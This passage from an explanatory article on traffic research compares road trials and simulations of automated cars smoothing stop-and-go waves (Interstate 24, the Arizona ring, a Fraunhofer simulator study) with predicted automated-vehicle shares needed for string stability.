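The effect of the whole fleet is harder to measure. Korbmacher and colleagues summarise another paper from the trial as showing that the learned controller improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves, but they do not say by how much. More than 150,000 vehicles use this road every day, and the number of vehicles, the weather and any crashes differ from one morning to the next. The trial lasted one working week, which provided few comparable mornings, so an effect would have to be large to stand out from these differences. Comparing traffic ahead of and behind each test car avoids part of this problem, because both groups drive on the same road within minutes of each other.

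### Phantom jams in a driving simulator

Seibold has since begun related work in Germany as a guest researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Mathematics. The German science news service idw announced the project in *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* ("Research against the phantom jam", September 2026). The team is using the RODOS driving simulator to study how human behaviour, vehicle automation and traffic flow affect one another. It wants to learn, among other things, whether drivers themselves can help prevent jams, as the trained driver did in Arizona. The studies are still under way, and the announcement reports no results.

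A simulator can show many drivers exactly the same slowdown, which none of the road trials could do. Researchers could then measure how delays and gaps differ between people, and whether one person responds the same way twice. They could also put the same person behind a string-stable car and an unstable one. But people may keep different gaps when a mistake cannot hurt them. Unless several simulators are linked, the other drivers in the platoon are models, so measuring how a slowdown grows along a line of real people still requires real cars.

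### How do the results compare with the predicted shares?

The predicted minimum shares of automated cars include about 6 per cent from Wu and colleagues, 15 per cent for Bahavarnia and Taha's drivers, and 50 per cent for drivers like the one Hajdu and colleagues measured.

Traffic on the Arizona ring became much smoother with less than 5 per cent of the cars automated, a smaller share than any of these figures. That result does not refute the figures, because they apply to cars that follow the speed changes of the car ahead at every frequency, while the controlled car on the ring mostly held a speed that suited the whole ring.

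The automated share on Interstate 24 was too low to ensure string stability under any of these predictions, and the measurements are consistent with that. At 25 metres per car, a share of 1 to 3 per cent puts automated cars 800 to 2,500 metres apart in each lane, so waves have room to grow again between them, as they did behind the RAV4. If the RAV4's 600-metre reach were typical, about 4 per cent of the cars in a lane would have to be automated for the whole lane to be within reach of one. This is a rough estimate from a single wave, and it applies to smoothing traffic, a weaker goal than guaranteeing head-to-tail stability.

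Older simulations of ordinary ACC had similarly promising results. Korbmacher and colleagues cite studies in which equipping 20 per cent of vehicles almost eliminated congestion, and one in which even 10 per cent made traffic smoother. Those results depend on how the simulated ACC responds. Production systems like the ones tested would amplify slow oscillations, so adding more of them would make those oscillations worse.

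None of the open-road experiments has tested the central prediction, that a line of mixed traffic becomes head-to-tail string stable above a certain automated share. Testing it would require raising the share step by step in otherwise similar traffic and measuring the disturbance at both ends of the line. Road experiments also haven't tested the prediction that longer human reaction delays raise the required share, or the benefit that Molnár and colleagues found in simulation when an automated car uses data from drivers far behind it. The road test by Hajdu and colleagues came closest to testing a string-stability design among real drivers, but it measured no drivers behind the automated car.

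The fleet on Interstate 24 was large enough to test the 15 per cent prediction in one lane. A single lane of the 4.2-mile camera section holds about 270 cars if each takes up 25 metres of road, so about 40 of them would have to be automated. The researchers would have to send those cars in at even intervals, keep other drivers from changing lanes too often, and repeat the run with the control switched off.
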